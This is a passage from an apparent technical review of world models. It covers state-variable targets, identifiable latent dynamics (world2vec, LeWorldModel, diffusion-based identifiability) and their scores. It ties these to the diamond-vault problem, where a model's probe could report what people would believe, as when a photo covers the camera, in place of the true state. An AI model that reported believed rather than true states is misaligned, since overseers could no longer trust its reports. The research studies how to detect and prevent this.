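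State-variable targets address the objection more directly. In a simulator, designers know where the diamond is even when the camera doesn't show it, so they can train the model to predict its position, including in examples where the camera is blocked. A probe that outputs only what people would believe would get those examples wrong.

How well this works depends on how well the examples cover the cases that matter. For a physical robot, designers can stage some kinds of interference and measure what really happened, but they can't label kinds nobody has thought of. They also have to choose the variables in advance, which gives up part of the appeal of learning from raw video.

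In PokeWorld, state-variable targets improved probe scores much more than forecasts. Tan and colleagues cite a similar finding from JEPA-x, another latent-predicting model, where a state target made the state easier to read without improving the model's predictions. A model trained this way could answer a question about the diamond correctly while planning with a forecast that doesn't depend on the answer. To check for this, a researcher would have to change the diamond's position in otherwise identical cases and see whether the forecast changes as it should.

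### Identifiable dynamics

Another remedy tries to limit which latent states a model can learn, without labelling their contents. A representation is identifiable if every model that minimizes the loss learns the same state, apart from a simple change of coordinates. In the strongest results, that change is affine, meaning that one state equals the other multiplied by a matrix, plus a constant. Proving such results requires assumptions about the environment and its observations.

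Schmidt and colleagues designed world2vec to turn these proofs into a working method. It learns without reward or reconstruction. Its encoder reads three frames, so that it can infer velocities, and its dynamics model predicts how fast the latent state is changing:

ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt F(zₜ, aₜ)

Here F is a small network and Δt is the time between frames. During training, the model applies this step 10 to 40 times in a row and compares every predicted state with the encoding of the real frames. To prevent collapse, one version uses a contrastive penalty and another uses SIGReg. Both have about 300,000 parameters, compared with 5 million for TD-MPC2.

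On the three control tasks, world2vec's average LRC after one second was 98% with the contrastive penalty and 96% with SIGReg. Simpler versions that predicted only one step ahead scored 51% and 37%. Much of the gain came from longer training rollouts. With SIGReg, lengthening them from 1 to 20 steps raised the score from 61.5% to 98.7% on Reacher and from 0% to 86.4% on CartPole.

The contrastive version earned rewards of 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher, close to or above those of the reward-trained agents. On CartPole it earned only 232, although its LRC there was 97.7%. The SIGReg version also failed on CartPole, and may have failed partly because its latent state left out much of the environment. In the researchers' development tests, the model predicted that state well, with an LRC of 88.9%, but a small network could recover from it only 39% of the variation in the cart and pole's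 true state. The network could recover 80% from the contrastive version's latent state, so missing information is a less convincing explanation for that version's failure.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel on their own Reacher recordings. Its LRC rose to 95.2%, but it reached only 14.7% of goals 25 steps away. When trained on the original LeWorldModel recordings, it had reached 81.6% of such goals in the original test, but its LRC on the new recordings was 0%. The researchers think this is because LRC measures accuracy for random actions, while a planner searches for unusual action sequences whose results the model may predict badly. A good score on one set of recordings therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate in the situations where the planner will use it.

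The test of identifiability was to train several copies of each model and measure how well an affine map could turn one copy's latent states into another's. The match was above 95% for world2vec, 87.5% for TD-MPC2 and 43.4% for DreamerV3. It was 99.5% for LeWorldModel, even though that model's rollouts were the worst in the same comparison. Different copies of a model can therefore learn matching representations without learning how those representations change.

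In a separate experiment without actions, the researchers replaced F with a weighted sum of simple polynomial terms and trained it on 71 chaotic systems, which gives equations a person can read. For one selected system, they displayed the learned equations alongside the true ones, but they needed the true state to convert the learned equations into physical coordinates. Without that conversion, the learned equations would describe latent numbers of unknown meaning.

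Identifiability could still make the vault problem easier. If a latent state of d numbers differed from the true state only by an affine change of coordinates, d + 1 suitably varied labelled cases would determine the map between them. That map would also apply to unlabelled cases, so a probe using it would be unlikely to report what people would believe instead of what is true. World2vec doesn't yet offer this guarantee. An affine map wasn't expected to recover the true state in the control tasks, because those tasks have no random variation. In the chaotic systems, adding noise raised the typical accuracy of such a map from about 70% to 97%.

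In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) apply the same idea to a diffusion model already trained to generate video. They freeze the generator and train a small network that maps its latent codes to new coordinates, using extra information such as time or the control signals. They prove that, under certain conditions, each new coordinate corresponds to one variable of the true state. For a simulated two-legged robot, a model of the dynamics in these coordinates predicted the direction and timing of responses to disturbances it hadn't been trained on. If this works more widely, designers could keep a video generator for its images and still have a state they can interpret.

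All of these proofs assume that different states of the environment lead to different observations, or at least to different short histories of observations. Sandilya and colleagues make the same assumption about the generator's latent codes. A photograph taped over the lens violates this assumption, because the camera then records the same image for different states. Identifiability can only help a researcher find information that the model received through its sensors.
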